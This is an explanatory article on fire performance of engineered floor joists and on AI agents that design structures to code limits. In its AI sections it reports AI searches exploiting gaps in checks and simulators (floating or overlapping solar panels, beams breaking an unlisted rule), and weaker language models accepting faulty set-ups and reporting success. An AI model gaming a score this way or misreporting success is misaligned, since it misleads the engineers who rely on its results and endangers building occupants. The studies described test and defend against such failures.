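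Engineered I-joists meet the same strength and stiffness rules with less wood. An I-joist has a timber flange along its top and bottom edges, where bending stresses are highest, and a thin vertical web between them, typically a 3/8-inch panel of glued wood strands. I-joists became widely used in the 1980s, when the market tripled (Zelinka, Bourne and colleagues, *Fire Resistance of Floor Framing Members*, 2024). A 12-inch I-joist weighs nearly as much as a 2-by-10 of the same length, but it is stronger and stiffer, so builders can place the joists farther apart. Using I-joists every 24 inches instead of 2-by-10s every 16 reduces the total weight of a floor's joists by about 40 percent.

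### Why thin webs fail early

Fire attacks a joist from below and from both sides. The usual American calculation assumes that after t minutes in a standard furnace, each exposed face has lost a depth of

a = 1.64 × t^0.813 millimetres

This includes a 20 percent allowance for hot, weakened wood behind the char. The joist can then carry

R = 2.85 × (b − 2a)(d − a)² / bd²

times its design load, where b is its original thickness and d its original depth. The 2.85 is the assumed ratio of the wood's real bending strength to the value that designers may use.

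An unburned 2-by-10 can carry 2.85 times its design load. After 11.2 minutes of burning, only about 15 of its 38 millimetres of thickness remain, and it can only just carry its design load. Under half that load, it lasts 15.5 minutes.

The web of an I-joist is 9.5 millimetres thick. The formula is meant for solid timber, but applied to the web it gives a burn-through time of just under four minutes. Without the web, the flanges no longer work together as one deep beam. Checks of strength and stiffness miss this weakness because they cover only the unburned joist.

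### Furnace and basement tests

UL, an American product-testing company, compared the two kinds of floor in 2008 and again in a series published in 2012, the second time with funding from NIST. *Fire Service Collapse Hazard Floor Furnace Experiments* (Kerber, Samuels and colleagues, 2012) reports both series. The furnace exposed a 14-by-17-foot floor to a standard fire that reaches about 540°C in five minutes and 700°C in ten.

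Most floors carried a light load similar to that in a furnished room during a fire, with 40 pounds per square foot along two edges and two 300-pound mannequins representing firefighters near the middle. Other floors carried the full design load of their joists.

| Floor | Load | Protection underneath | Collapse (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-10 joists | Light | None | 18:45 |
| 12-inch I-joists | Light | None | 6:03 |
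| Timber trusses with metal webs | Light | None | 5:30 |
| 2-by-10 joists | Light | Half-inch gypsum board | 44:45 |
| 12-inch I-joists | Light | Half-inch gypsum board | 26:45 |
| 12-inch I-joists | Light | Coating that swells in heat | 17:50 |
| 12-inch I-joists | Light | Fire-retardant coating | 8:40 |
| 2-by-10 joists | Full | None | 7:04 |
| 2-by-8 joists from about 1940 | Full | None | 18:05 |
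| 12-inch I-joists | Full | None | 2:20 |

At both load levels, the unprotected 2-by-10 floor lasted about three times as long as the I-joist floor. The light-load comparison somewhat favours the 2-by-10s, because UL placed them closer together than the I-joists. Under full load, all the joists were 24 inches apart.

Kerber, Backstrom and colleagues (2012) burned ten floors above simulated basements in a related project, reported in *Full-Scale Floor System Field and Laboratory Fire Experiments*. Solid timber floors collapsed after 11 minutes 57 seconds on average, and engineered floors after 7 minutes. Collapse times ranged from 3 minutes 28 seconds to 12 minutes 45 seconds. Restricting the air supply delayed collapse by between 49 seconds and 2 minutes 40 seconds. The load made little difference to these results, unlike in the furnace tests.

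### Why some solid joists lasted only seven minutes

The new 2-by-10s collapsed after 7 minutes 4 seconds under full load, while the smaller 2-by-8s, salvaged from an old house in Ohio, lasted 18 minutes 5 seconds. Kerber and colleagues suggested that timber itself may have changed. In *A Literature Review of the Fire Performance of Floor Assemblies* (2022), from the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), Bwalya, Su and Bénichou attribute the difference to load, because the standard method puts more weight on the deeper joists.

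Floors fail sooner in a fire when they carry more load. In tests that the US Forest Products Laboratory published in 1983, 2-by-10 floors lasted about 17 to 18.5 minutes under 11 pounds per square foot, but only 5.5 to 7.5 minutes under 79. But UL calculated the loads on its old and new joists from the same assumed timber strength. Both should have been under the same stress, so the extra weight alone does not explain the gap.

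The old wood was probably better than UL assumed. At equal stress, the old 2-by-8s should have sagged about 20 percent more under UL's load than the deeper 2-by-10s, but they sagged less than half as much, 0.09 inches compared with 0.19. Stiff timber tends to be strong, and UL did not know the grade of the old joists. Their true utilization was probably lower than the calculated 100 percent, which would have let them lose more wood to the fire before failing.

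Seven minutes is not typical of all modern timber either. Zelinka and colleagues tested seven pairs of 2-by-10s at full load in a smaller furnace, and only one pair failed before the calculated 11.2 minutes. Builders had been relying on a property that varied widely, partly because no timber grade or building rule controlled it.

### Danger to occupants and firefighters

The NRC burned a mock sofa and 190 kilograms of wood in the basement of a full-size test house to study what an early floor collapse would mean for people inside. The floor above carried half the live load specified in the Canadian code. With the basement door open, the unprotected solid timber floor failed after 12 minutes 20 seconds. Engineered floors failed after 5 minutes 25 seconds to 8 minutes 10 seconds, which the NRC summarizes as 35 to 60 percent sooner. With a gypsum board ceiling, all the floor types tested lasted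 20 to 24 minutes, and the engineered floors had almost no disadvantage.

Occupants would usually have been in mortal danger before the floor failed. With the basement door open and no ceiling protection, thick smoke filled the ground floor after about three minutes. Heat or carbon monoxide would have incapacitated an average healthy adult there about half a minute later. The type of floor hardly affected these times, because the smoke came mainly from the sofa. The floor collapsed before conditions became incapacitating in only one test, which had a truss floor and a closed basement door, and the difference was 12 seconds. Bwalya and colleagues report that the NRC concluded floor failure did not appear to be the critical issue for occupants.

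This conclusion does not cover people in an upstairs bedroom with the door closed. Such a room remained survivable throughout the tests, so they might still need rescue after the floor below had weakened. The NRC also excluded firefighters from the project. According to US Fire Administration figures that Kerber and colleagues cite, crews reach about three-quarters of fires within 8 minutes and nine-tenths within 11. These times do not include the minutes before anyone reports the fire, so crews may arrive just as an unprotected floor is about to fail.

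Firefighters also have no reliable way to tell from above that a floor has weakened. They often strike it with a tool to feel for softness, but in most of UL's 2012 furnace tests the panels on top were still in place when the joists gave way. Thermal cameras did not help either. Just before one I-joist floor collapsed, its panels were about 770°C underneath and 73°C on top. In the basement fires every floor sagged before it fell, but solid timber sagged less than 6 inches, which a crew in smoke could easily miss.

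### Deaths on engineered floors

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigates firefighter deaths. Its report *Volunteer Fire Fighter Dies After Falling Through Floor* describes a basement fire in Tennessee in January 2007. The house was three years old, and its I-joists had no protection underneath. A 24-year-old volunteer went back inside after his crew had noticed the floor becoming spongy, and the floor collapsed under him. NIOSH recommended that code officials consider requiring a fire barrier on such floors.

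The floor in Tennessee fell 28 minutes after the fire department received the call, which is longer than any unprotected floor lasted in the UL or NRC tests. The fire may have taken some time to reach that part of the floor, but it is uncertain whether solid joists would have saved him.

In 2006, an engineer from a career fire department in Wisconsin died after falling through a floor of exposed I-joists and trusses. NIOSH found that the weakness could not be detected from above. NIOSH's *Volunteer Deputy Fire Chief Dies after Falling Through Floor Hole* describes a death in Indiana the same year, when a deputy chief fell through a failed I-joist floor in a house built in 2004. An earlier NIOSH report, *First-Floor Collapse During Residential Basement Fire*, describes the deaths of two firefighters when a floor of lightweight trusses collapsed.

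Firefighters have also died in collapses of floors with solid timber joists. Kerber and colleagues list 13 fatal floor collapses in residential and mixed-use buildings that NIOSH had investigated since 1997. Eight involved solid timber and five involved engineered joists or trusses. These counts do not show which kind is more dangerous, because solid joists may have been far more common at the time.

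### The old joist as the yardstick

In May 2010 the International Code Council approved a rule for the 2012 International Residential Code, a model code for houses that American states and localities can adopt. The rule requires half-inch gypsum board, a 5/8-inch wood panel or something equivalent on the underside of floors that have no other fire-resistance requirement. It exempts floors above spaces with sprinklers, floors above crawl spaces with no storage or fuel-burning appliances, and up to 80 square feet of floor per storey.

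It also exempts solid joists of at least 2-by-10, and any other floor with proven equivalent fire performance. The American Wood Council's *Basis of IRC Membrane Protection Provisions*, an industry paper, explains that many in the fire service knew unprotected solid joists from decades of use "with few problems". Code writers had never required the 2-by-10 to resist fire, but because of this record they took it as the minimum acceptable floor and used its fire performance as the standard for its replacements.

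Kerber and colleagues questioned this choice and argued that future codes should require protection for solid joists as well. Even the lightly loaded 2-by-10 floor in their comparison collapsed while firefighters might still have been working on it, so it left little or no margin. The eight fatal collapses of solid timber floors also make the record look less reassuring, although the list does not give joist sizes.

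To apply the exemption, engineers had to express "equivalent to a 2-by-10" as a number of minutes. They used the calculated time for a joist at half its design load, which is 15.5 minutes. The American Wood Council defends the half load as conservative, because surveys have found lower average loads on residential floors and many occupants would have left during a fire. At full load, the calculated requirement would have been 11.2 minutes, but each product would also have had to carry twice the load in the test.

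The benchmark had little direct experimental support. Zelinka and colleagues found no published tests of solid 2-by-10s at half load. In their own tests, the average life was at least as long as the calculation predicts, which supports the benchmark, though they used a smaller furnace than the standard one.

### Proving equivalence

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Demonstrating Equivalent Fire Performance for Wood-Based Floor Framing Members* (2022) requires a joist to carry at least half its design bending load for 15 minutes 30 seconds in a furnace test that follows the standard temperature curve. The joist fails if it breaks or sags by more than a fortieth of its span. It also fails if the sagging slows down without recovering, unless the manufacturer can show that the joist is still carrying its load in the same way.

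ASTM requires manufacturers to test the weakest version they want to sell. For an I-joist, this means the smallest flanges, the thinnest web and the shallowest depth. If builders may cut holes in the web, the test joist must have at least one hole in a zone of high shear. The floor panels above must have gaps between them and no glue, so that they reinforce the joist only slightly. These conditions suit optimized products well because the tested joist is at the limit of what the approval allows.

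Manufacturers can still design for the test. APA, an engineered-wood trade association, lists eleven approved alternatives to a full protective layer in *Fire Protection of Floors Constructed with Prefabricated Wood I-Joists* (2024). One attaches gypsum board only to the webs, and another places mineral wool between the joists. Such methods can be a sensible use of material, but a product that barely lasts 15.5 minutes in the furnace may not match a 2-by-10 in a real fire. The NRC's sofa fire, for example, heated the basement faster than the standard curve for the first 12 minutes. A test in a furnished room would be a useful but expensive held-out check.

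The rule also allows two different levels of protection. UL's I-joist floor with a gypsum ceiling lasted 26 minutes 45 seconds at roughly 40 percent of its design load, while an approved alternative needs to last only 15 minutes 30 seconds at 50 percent. The difference in load probably explains only part of the gap. A search for the cheapest permitted floor would return the alternative whenever it cost less than the ceiling.

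Adoption has been uneven. Eight states had enacted the rule, some with changes, when the American Wood Council wrote its paper, which discusses the 2015 edition of the code. In 2024 APA still advised designers to check locally because some jurisdictions had not adopted the rule. In 2020 Canada began accepting I-joists tested by the same method, but according to Bwalya and colleagues, its 2020 building code did not require a ceiling finish under any floor in a house.

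## AI agents that design buildings to code limits

The thinner walls, hulls and floor joists of the earlier cases took years to spread, but AI agents can now search for a lighter design in minutes. Most of them combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary engineering software. The language model reads the client's requirements and proposes a structure. The software calculates how the structure responds to its loads and checks the results against the design code's limits. If a check fails, the language model receives the results and proposes a change. The cycle repeats until every check passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

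*Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that designs warehouse racks. Separate agents find the loads, analyse the rack, compare its capacity with the load and report whether it is adequate. On one problem, a single agent failed in all ten attempts, while the team of agents succeeded in all ten. Liang and colleagues estimate that the system cuts about two hours of expert work to minutes.

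### Repairing a design until it complies

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues at Fuzhou University, 2026) measures how much the repeated checking contributes, using 44 small structures: beams, trusses and frames of two to four storeys. After each proposal, a program lists every violation and its size, and the next prompt includes the direction of the correction. If a beam sags 21 percent more than the code allows, for example, the language model is told to use a deeper section or a better grade of material, and not to use a smaller section. The loop allows up to ten rounds of repair.

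A second stage tries to improve designs that already comply. The program scores each one out of 100 for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the combined score is below 70, or safety or economy is too low, the language model produces three alternatives and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. When the safety score is below 75, the language model may not shrink the section or choose a weaker material. If safety and economy are both low, safety takes priority.

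The share of designs that complied with the code was 56.8 percent without feedback and 98.6 percent with it. The remaining failures, about six in 440 runs, were all frames with an unsuitable layout that changing the member sizes could not fix. The system reported these as noncompliant.

Average material use fell by 5.8 percent, even though the feedback loop had to strengthen the deficient designs. The lowest safety factor in each design averaged 10.4 without feedback and 6.7 with it. Luo and colleagues infer that the language model had made many members far too large and the loop trimmed them. A factor of 6.7 still leaves a lot of slack, but the structures differ so much that the average does not show how close the weakest ones came to their limits.

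The rule against shrinking members would preserve some spare capacity, but a test on nine structures provides little evidence that it was needed. When Luo and colleagues removed the second-stage rules, every design still complied and the average score barely changed, from 72.4 to 72.0. They report no safety factors for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the language model reduced safety to save material. The scoring also rewards high stress and similar utilization across members, even though the twenty-member frame showed that bringing every member to its limit together makes the whole frame less reliable.

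### Finding the smallest column that passes

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on whole buildings. The team assembled 3,577 design problems under the codes of China, Europe, the United States, India, Japan and New Zealand. They reconstructed 2,010 of the buildings from the literature, based 658 on real buildings and invented 832. The other 77 were towers with complex shapes. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes a program in plain words and accepts whatever the language model writes as long as it runs.

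Their agent, PE-Loop, judges a design by its margin on each check:

ρj = sj × (limj − qj) / |limj|

Here qj is the calculated quantity and limj is the code's limit. The sign sj is +1 if the limit is a maximum and −1 if it is a minimum. Suppose the code lets one floor move 10 millimetres relative to the next, and the calculated movement is 8 millimetres. The margin is 0.20, which is 1 minus the utilization of 0.80. The design passes if its smallest margin, V, is at least zero. The search uses only the sign of each margin, so it treats a design that passes by 1 percent the same as one that passes by 30 percent.

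The language model chooses the general arrangement, including how many concrete cores and walls help the frame resist sideways forces. A conventional search program then looks for the smallest square column with which that arrangement passes, choosing from 45 sizes between 0.30 and 2.50 metres in steps of 5 centimetres. It tries the largest first. If that fails, no column is big enough, and the language model has to change something else, for example by adding a wall. If it passes, the program tests a size in the middle, discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Six steps are enough to find the size, and a final analysis confirms it, so the column search takes at most eight of the 15 analyses the agent can use.

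This method assumes that a thicker column never makes the smallest margin worse. If that is wrong for some building, the final analysis still ensures that the chosen design passes, but a smaller column might have passed too. A thicker column uses more concrete, so the smallest one that passes is also the cheapest for that arrangement. Little slack remains apart from what comes from rounding the column size. Going from 1.25 to 1.30 metres, for instance, makes a column 17 percent stiffer in bending.

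The checks mostly cover the whole building: how far it sways and twists, how stiff it is for its weight, and how much the top of a tall building shakes in the wind. The software does not supply the forces in individual members, so the agent cannot apply the Chinese code's limit on compression in columns. Passing this benchmark therefore does not establish that every column is strong enough. Chile's 1996 code had a similar gap, with no limit on compression in walls.

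### Checks the agent could not aim for

After the agent finished, Jiang and colleagues ran held-out checks on each design. For the earthquake check, they chose the recording that best matched the shaking in the building's code from 44 recordings of 22 real earthquakes. They scaled it to the code's level, calculated the building's movement moment by moment, and applied the same limit on sideways movement as before. The wind check used three ten-minute series of wind speeds. Another check applied a Chinese rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth.

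An exhaustive search without a language model had already sorted most of the buildings by difficulty. Changing the column size was enough for 1,836 of them, 345 also needed another core or wall, and the search found no solution for 1,035. Jiang and colleagues scored the agents on 130 buildings from the middle group, with three attempts at each. The table shows PE-Loop's results with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first with the beam rule held out and then with it built into the search.

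| Check | Beam rule held out | Beam rule in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks used in the search | 91% | 62% |
| Held-out earthquake check | 61% | 52% |
| Held-out wind check | 70% | 54% |
| Beam rule | 46% | 62% |
| All of the above | 36% | 45% |

All the percentages are shares of the 390 attempts. In the first version, a third of the designs that satisfied the code checks failed the earthquake check, and almost a quarter failed the wind check. These loads were not meant to be more severe than the code's. But a building designed exactly to the limit on movement will fail if an earthquake recording moves it slightly more than the simplified calculation predicts. If recordings exceed the prediction as often as they fall short of it, about half of such buildings would fail. Failure here means moving too far in one simulated earthquake, which is much less serious than collapse.

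The beam rule is a clearer case of a search using a gap in its instructions. When a design failed a check, PE-Loop first thickened the columns, and the program deepened the beams in proportion. Thicker columns also shorten the clear span between them. With columns 6 metres apart and the default proportions, any column thicker than 1.43 metres breaks the rule. In a separate set of 59 buildings, 72 percent of the agent's otherwise successful designs broke it, and making the beams shallower would have fixed 123 of the 126 violations.

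Adding the missing rule to the search removed many designs that had passed the other checks only by violating it. The share of designs that passed every check rose, and the average volume of concrete fell by 10 percent, though part of that drop may be due to a different mix of successful buildings. The fix was easy once the researchers had identified the rule, but the agent could not have discovered from its other checks that the rule mattered.

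Jiang and colleagues also tested four general-purpose coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents had the same analysis software and the same 15 analyses but decided for themselves when a design was finished. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 31 percent of Claude Code's designs passed every check, compared with 36 percent of PE-Loop's. The coding agents also broke the beam rule in 43 to 51 percent of their otherwise successful designs for the 59 buildings, so the problem is not specific to one search method.

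On those 59 buildings, PE-Loop and the exhaustive search without a language model satisfied the ordinary code checks equally often. PE-Loop's designs used 5.7 percent more concrete, and 72 percent of them passed the held-out wind check, compared with only 19 to 31 percent of designs from searches without a language model. The extra concrete may have helped a lot, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because the coding agents used even less concrete than the exhaustive search, and in the main test Claude Code's compliant designs passed the wind check about as often as PE-Loop's. Where the material goes probably matters too, as it did for the L-shaped beams optimized for reliability.

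Jiang and colleagues do not calculate β for any of these buildings or compare the agents' designs with those of human engineers, which might have failed some of the same checks. Both held-out simulations used the same physical model as the search and assumed that the structure stays elastic, so they could not reveal errors in the model. The results do show that designs found by searching against a list of code checks often fail reasonable checks that were not on the list.

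### When a language model judges the design

Some agents rely on a language model to decide whether a design is acceptable. Jiang and colleagues tested this approach by replacing the software's verdict with that of a language model, which saw the requirements, the code limits and the design's dimensions but none of the analysis results. They ran 60 of the buildings three times each. The language model accepted 49 percent of the designs, but 58 percent of those broke at least one limit, so only 21 percent of all the designs were both accepted and compliant. A stronger language model was no better, as 57 percent of the designs it accepted broke a limit. When the software gave the verdict, 78 percent of the designs complied.

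This is strong evidence against judging a building from its dimensions alone, but weaker evidence against using language models as reviewers, since a model that could run its own analysis might do much better.

When the software controlled the process, the choice of language model made little difference. The share of PE-Loop's designs that passed the held-out checks varied by only about 3 to 4 percentage points across four models. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between two models, but they compared them on only five structures.

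Reliable software can still give wrong results if the building is described to it incorrectly. A language model may confuse the length of one span with the total length of a beam, or apply a load in the wrong direction. The Fuzhou system therefore draws the structure with its supports and loads and asks the user to confirm it before the analysis starts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had a person set up the simulations because weaker language models accepted incorrect set-ups and reported success. These mistakes are gross errors, which β does not account for.

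### Exploiting flaws in a simulator

A search can also exploit errors in the software that scores its designs. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the requirements from gaps in the model of the world used to test them. The missing beam rule was a gap in the requirements. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt encountered gaps in a model when they used AI to design solar structures (*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, 2026).

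Flat solar panels catch little light when the sun is low, so the Google team looked for three-dimensional arrangements that would collect more over a summer day in Boston. A language model wrote programs that placed triangular panels inside a box above a flat roof. A simulator traced the sunlight, worked out which panels were in shadow, and calculated the energy collected that day. The search kept modifying the programs to increase this energy.

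The first designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air because the simulator tracked light and shadow and did not require panels to be supported. The team added a test that starts with the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. A design receives a heavy penalty if the test cannot reach every panel.

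The search then found a second flaw in the simulator, which checked for obstructions only at separate points and with limited numerical precision. The search produced slivers of panel less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them, and the simulator missed some of these surfaces. Simulated light therefore passed through solid panels, and several panels collected the same light. Other designs avoided shadows by placing panels outside the permitted box.

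After each search, a coding agent and a human expert looked for results that broke the laws of physics. The agent then corrected the simulator or the scoring, and the search started again. The gains that remained were much smaller. The best human design in the comparison was an open cube. The winning structure collected 2.9 percent more energy than the cube with the same panel area. Another design collected 89 percent of the cube's energy with 40 percent less panel area.

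Even the corrected test for floating panels is weak by the standards of structural engineering. It counts two panels as connected if they touch at a single corner, whether or not the joint could survive a storm. This didn't matter in a study of sunlight, but a search that used the same test to design a real structure could make every joint that small.

Such behaviour is common in AI systems that optimize a score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results from researchers in several branches of machine learning. Many involve loopholes in a score or a simulated environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that this requires no deception or intent to evade the test. A floating panel is easy to notice, but reviewers may not think to check a building whose beams are slightly too deep, because it looks ordinary.

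### Why the best-looking design disappoints

A search can overestimate strength even when the software has no loopholes and is right on average. Suppose an agent compares many layouts with the same weight and the same true strength. Each strength calculation has a random error of about 5 percent, so some layouts appear stronger than others. The agent picks the layout with the highest calculated strength, probably because of an error that made it look stronger than it is, and trims it until it just meets the code.

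Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the running example, the loss of reliability is

Δβ = 0.05 × mN / 0.222

where mN is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

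| Layouts compared | Winner's true strength, relative to the calculation | β | Failure probability, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal on average | 3.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 7% lower | 3.5 | 4 times |
| 100 | 12% lower | 3.2 | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 18% lower | 2.9 | 23 times |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the total scatter stays at 0.222. If the example's strength variation already includes the calculation errors, selection narrows the scatter slightly, and each β after selection would be up to 0.1 higher. The assumption of independence matters more, because the same software often makes the same error on similar layouts, and an error common to all of them cannot affect which one is chosen. If four-fifths of the error variance is common to all the layouts, choosing the best of 100 lowers β only to about 3.5. The common error remains in the chosen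 layout, and comparing more layouts with the same software will not reveal it.

The effect is also weaker when the layouts really differ in quality, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the value of the option chosen from three is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error if the options are equally good. The overestimate falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

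Searches that include unfamiliar designs can overestimate strength even more. Suppose that 90 of 100 layouts are conventional, with typical errors of 5 percent in their calculated strength, and ten are unusual, with typical errors of 15 percent. The best-looking conventional layout is about 12 percent weaker than calculated, and the best-looking unusual one is about 21 percent weaker. The search will usually pick the unusual one, because larger errors can make a layout look much stronger than it is. It could favor thin-walled sections and slender frames for the same reason, since their strength is harder to predict.

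Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what one would have expected before calculating it. For normally distributed strengths and errors, the corrected value is

adjusted strength = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (calculated strength − average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the layouts' true strengths and σ that of the calculation errors. If the layouts are equally strong, τ is zero and the formula ignores all the apparent differences. A designer who sizes the winner on that basis gets back to a β of 3.8. If τ and σ are equal, a layout that appears 18 percent stronger than average counts as only 9 percent stronger. The formula is simple, but σ is hard to estimate without physical tests or a more accurate model, especially for a new kind of structure.

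Another remedy is to analyse the winning design again with a method whose errors are independent of the first. The second method's errors did not influence the choice of design, so they are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. Starostina and colleagues did something close to this for a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. An AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra adjusted up to about 1,650 dimensions to reduce strain in the bends of the mesh. One of its designs was 25 percent better than the original by the measure used in the search, and 14 percent better in a more detailed simulation that the agent never saw.

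The improvement was therefore real but a little over half as large as it first appeared. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the second simulation also included the crimping of the stent before use and damage to the metal. A later run improved the measure used in the search by 32 percent, but the team did not test that design in the detailed simulation.

A check that depends on the original model can repeat its errors, even if it uses new data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used a fitted model to evaluate policies that choose actions based on past data. The estimated gains were around 60 percent even when the true effect was zero. Neither an accurate model nor splitting the data between choosing and evaluating a policy reliably prevented this. Their setting is far from structural engineering, but the finding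 supports testing an optimized building with different software, and ideally with physical experiments.

### When design work costs almost nothing

The number of designs an engineer can compare has so far depended largely on labour. In *Algorithm Selection in Structural Optimization*, Clune (2013) described structural optimization as largely unused in practice despite an extensive academic literature. According to Luo and colleagues, one obstacle is that someone has to define the possible designs by hand and rebuild the model for every new problem. A language model can do much of this work from a written description.

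The Fuzhou agent took about two minutes per task on average and used about 0.05 yuan of computing, less than one US cent. At the British steel price quoted earlier, that would buy less than 10 grams of steel, while a day of an engineer's time costs about as much as a tonne. This comparison excludes the engineer's review and the extra fabrication work, and the structures were simple. Still, the agent is cheap enough to make it worth resizing members that no engineer would have had time to reconsider.

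More complicated work is also becoming affordable. The stent redesign with the 32 percent improvement cost $19 in language-model fees and required up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. Jiang and colleagues ran about 15,600 design attempts in eight days.

AI agents can resize a building's frame after every design change, which weakens two of the reasons British engineers have for leaving slack, the cost of design time and the risk of late changes. Engineers still have other reasons to leave it, since a building may change use, a fabricator may prefer repeated sections, and a builder may leave out reinforcement. If a client asks only for the lightest structure that meets the code, the design could lose the slack that covers these possibilities as well as the slack that nobody needed.

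Engineers may then spend more of their time reviewing. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on a structural analysis task at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts. The agent handled unexpected file formats, units and naming, and gave correct results in all ten runs. The company's verified software did the calculations, and engineers supervised the agent and made the final judgement. But the researchers warn that removing routine tasks can leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role. Tired reviewers are likely to miss more errors, and missed errors are more dangerous in a structure with no spare capacity.

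### Using the search to find failures

Weaknesses in these designs will be slow to show up in use. The Mitsubishi tankers cracked within five years, but the weakness of Chile's thin walls became obvious only in a great earthquake. The agents that designed buildings, solar structures and stents worked entirely in simulation, and the researchers did not follow any of the agents' designs into construction or use. For now, most evidence about failure has to come from deliberate tests.

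Agents could run many of these tests themselves. One agent could design the building, and another could look for a plausible earthquake, an initial bow in a column or the loss of a single member that would make it fail. The persistence that found gaps in the ray tracer would help to find gaps in the design. The computing need not cost much. All of Jiang and colleagues' held-out analyses took about 430 hours on one processor core, or less than two minutes per design attempt. Testing each building against all 44 earthquake recordings instead of one would take longer but still cost little compared with the building.

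The designing agent must not see the results of held-out checks too often. Suppose a bad design has a 10 percent chance of passing a check by luck. If the agent can submit ten such designs, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent, provided the outcomes are independent. The agent also learns about the check from each rejection and gradually starts designing to pass it. A reviewer could avoid this by limiting the number of submissions or saving some tests for the final design.

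An optimizer could also maximize reliability instead of minimizing weight. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does this with a statistical model that predicts how designs will perform and helps choose which to simulate next. For a building, the client could fix the budget and ask for the design with the highest reliability index, β. The search would then move material to where it reduces risk instead of removing it wherever the code allows.

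The search would still depend on an accurate estimate of the failure probability, which is hard to get from a small number of simulations. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) examines methods that use each simulation's result to decide where to look for failures next. In one set of 198 runs, 181 used up their budget without meeting the rule for accepting an estimate as accurate enough. The other 17 met the rule, but their estimates of the failure probability were 11 to 62 percent too low. The paper links such underestimates to ways of failing that the method had not found.

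With the worst of these errors, a structure with an estimated β of 3.8 would have a true β of about 3.55. This loss is smaller than the one from choosing the best-looking of 100 layouts in the running example. But an optimizer that compares many designs using such estimates would tend to choose one whose failures the method had missed, so the two errors would add up. The paper recommends checking separately that the method has covered each way the structure could fail.

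## How regulators and engineering institutions are responding to AI design

Professional bodies have mostly responded to AI by restating the old rule that a named engineer is responsible for a design, whatever tools helped produce it. In many places that rule has legal force. Most of the newer guidance on AI is only advisory and deals mainly with mistakes an AI system might make. It offers much less help with a design that contains no mistakes but only just satisfies every clause of the code.

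### Licensing rules and professional guidance

Each U.S. state licenses engineers and sets its own rules for them. In *Responsible Charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes the position that a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of engineering work. The term comes from a model law written by NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, and means direct control and personal supervision. NSPE expects the engineer to be involved from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. An engineer who asks an AI agent for a complete building design and then only looks over the drawings would have trouble meeting this description.

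NCEES also has a position statement on using AI responsibly, but states do not have to follow it. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to the state's engineers, draws their attention to the statement and notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. NSPE proposes holding the people who develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. If adopted, this would extend responsibility to the makers of a design agent. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), a notice for an October 2026 event, describes a working group that was still studying how AI changes a licensed engineer's obligations.

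Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, gives similar advice. Its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) treats the authority to sign off a design as personal, so an engineer cannot delegate it to a tool. The note says engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. For AI that influences design decisions, it recommends formal verification, traceable assumptions and an independent review.

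In Britain, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) published a position statement on AI, which the trade press covered on 9 November 2026. CIBSE says the statement supports innovation "while reinforcing professional accountability, human judgement and building safety". According to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*, the group set up to draft it included engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups. CIBSE's members mostly design heating, ventilation, lighting and similar systems, so the statement has little direct bearing on how strong a building's frame must be.

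Surveyors have gone further than engineers in regulating their own use of AI. RICS's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) took effect on 9 March 2026, and members and regulated firms must comply with it, according to Ward's *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (2026). Surveyors do not usually design structures, but their standard shows that a professional body can make AI rules binding on its members without new legislation.

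### Independent checks of AI work

The Institution of Structural Engineers gives the most specific advice on checking. Its *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior and strongly discourages using one to check a design without human review. A chartered or similarly licensed engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for it.

For more demanding checks, IStructE borrows categories from the British manual for road and bridge design. Category 2 and 3 checks require independence in people, process and tools. The designer must record which language model they used, and the checker must not use the same one. IStructE warns that many firms' in-house tools are "wrappers" around the same few commercial models, so two tools with different names can miss the same errors.

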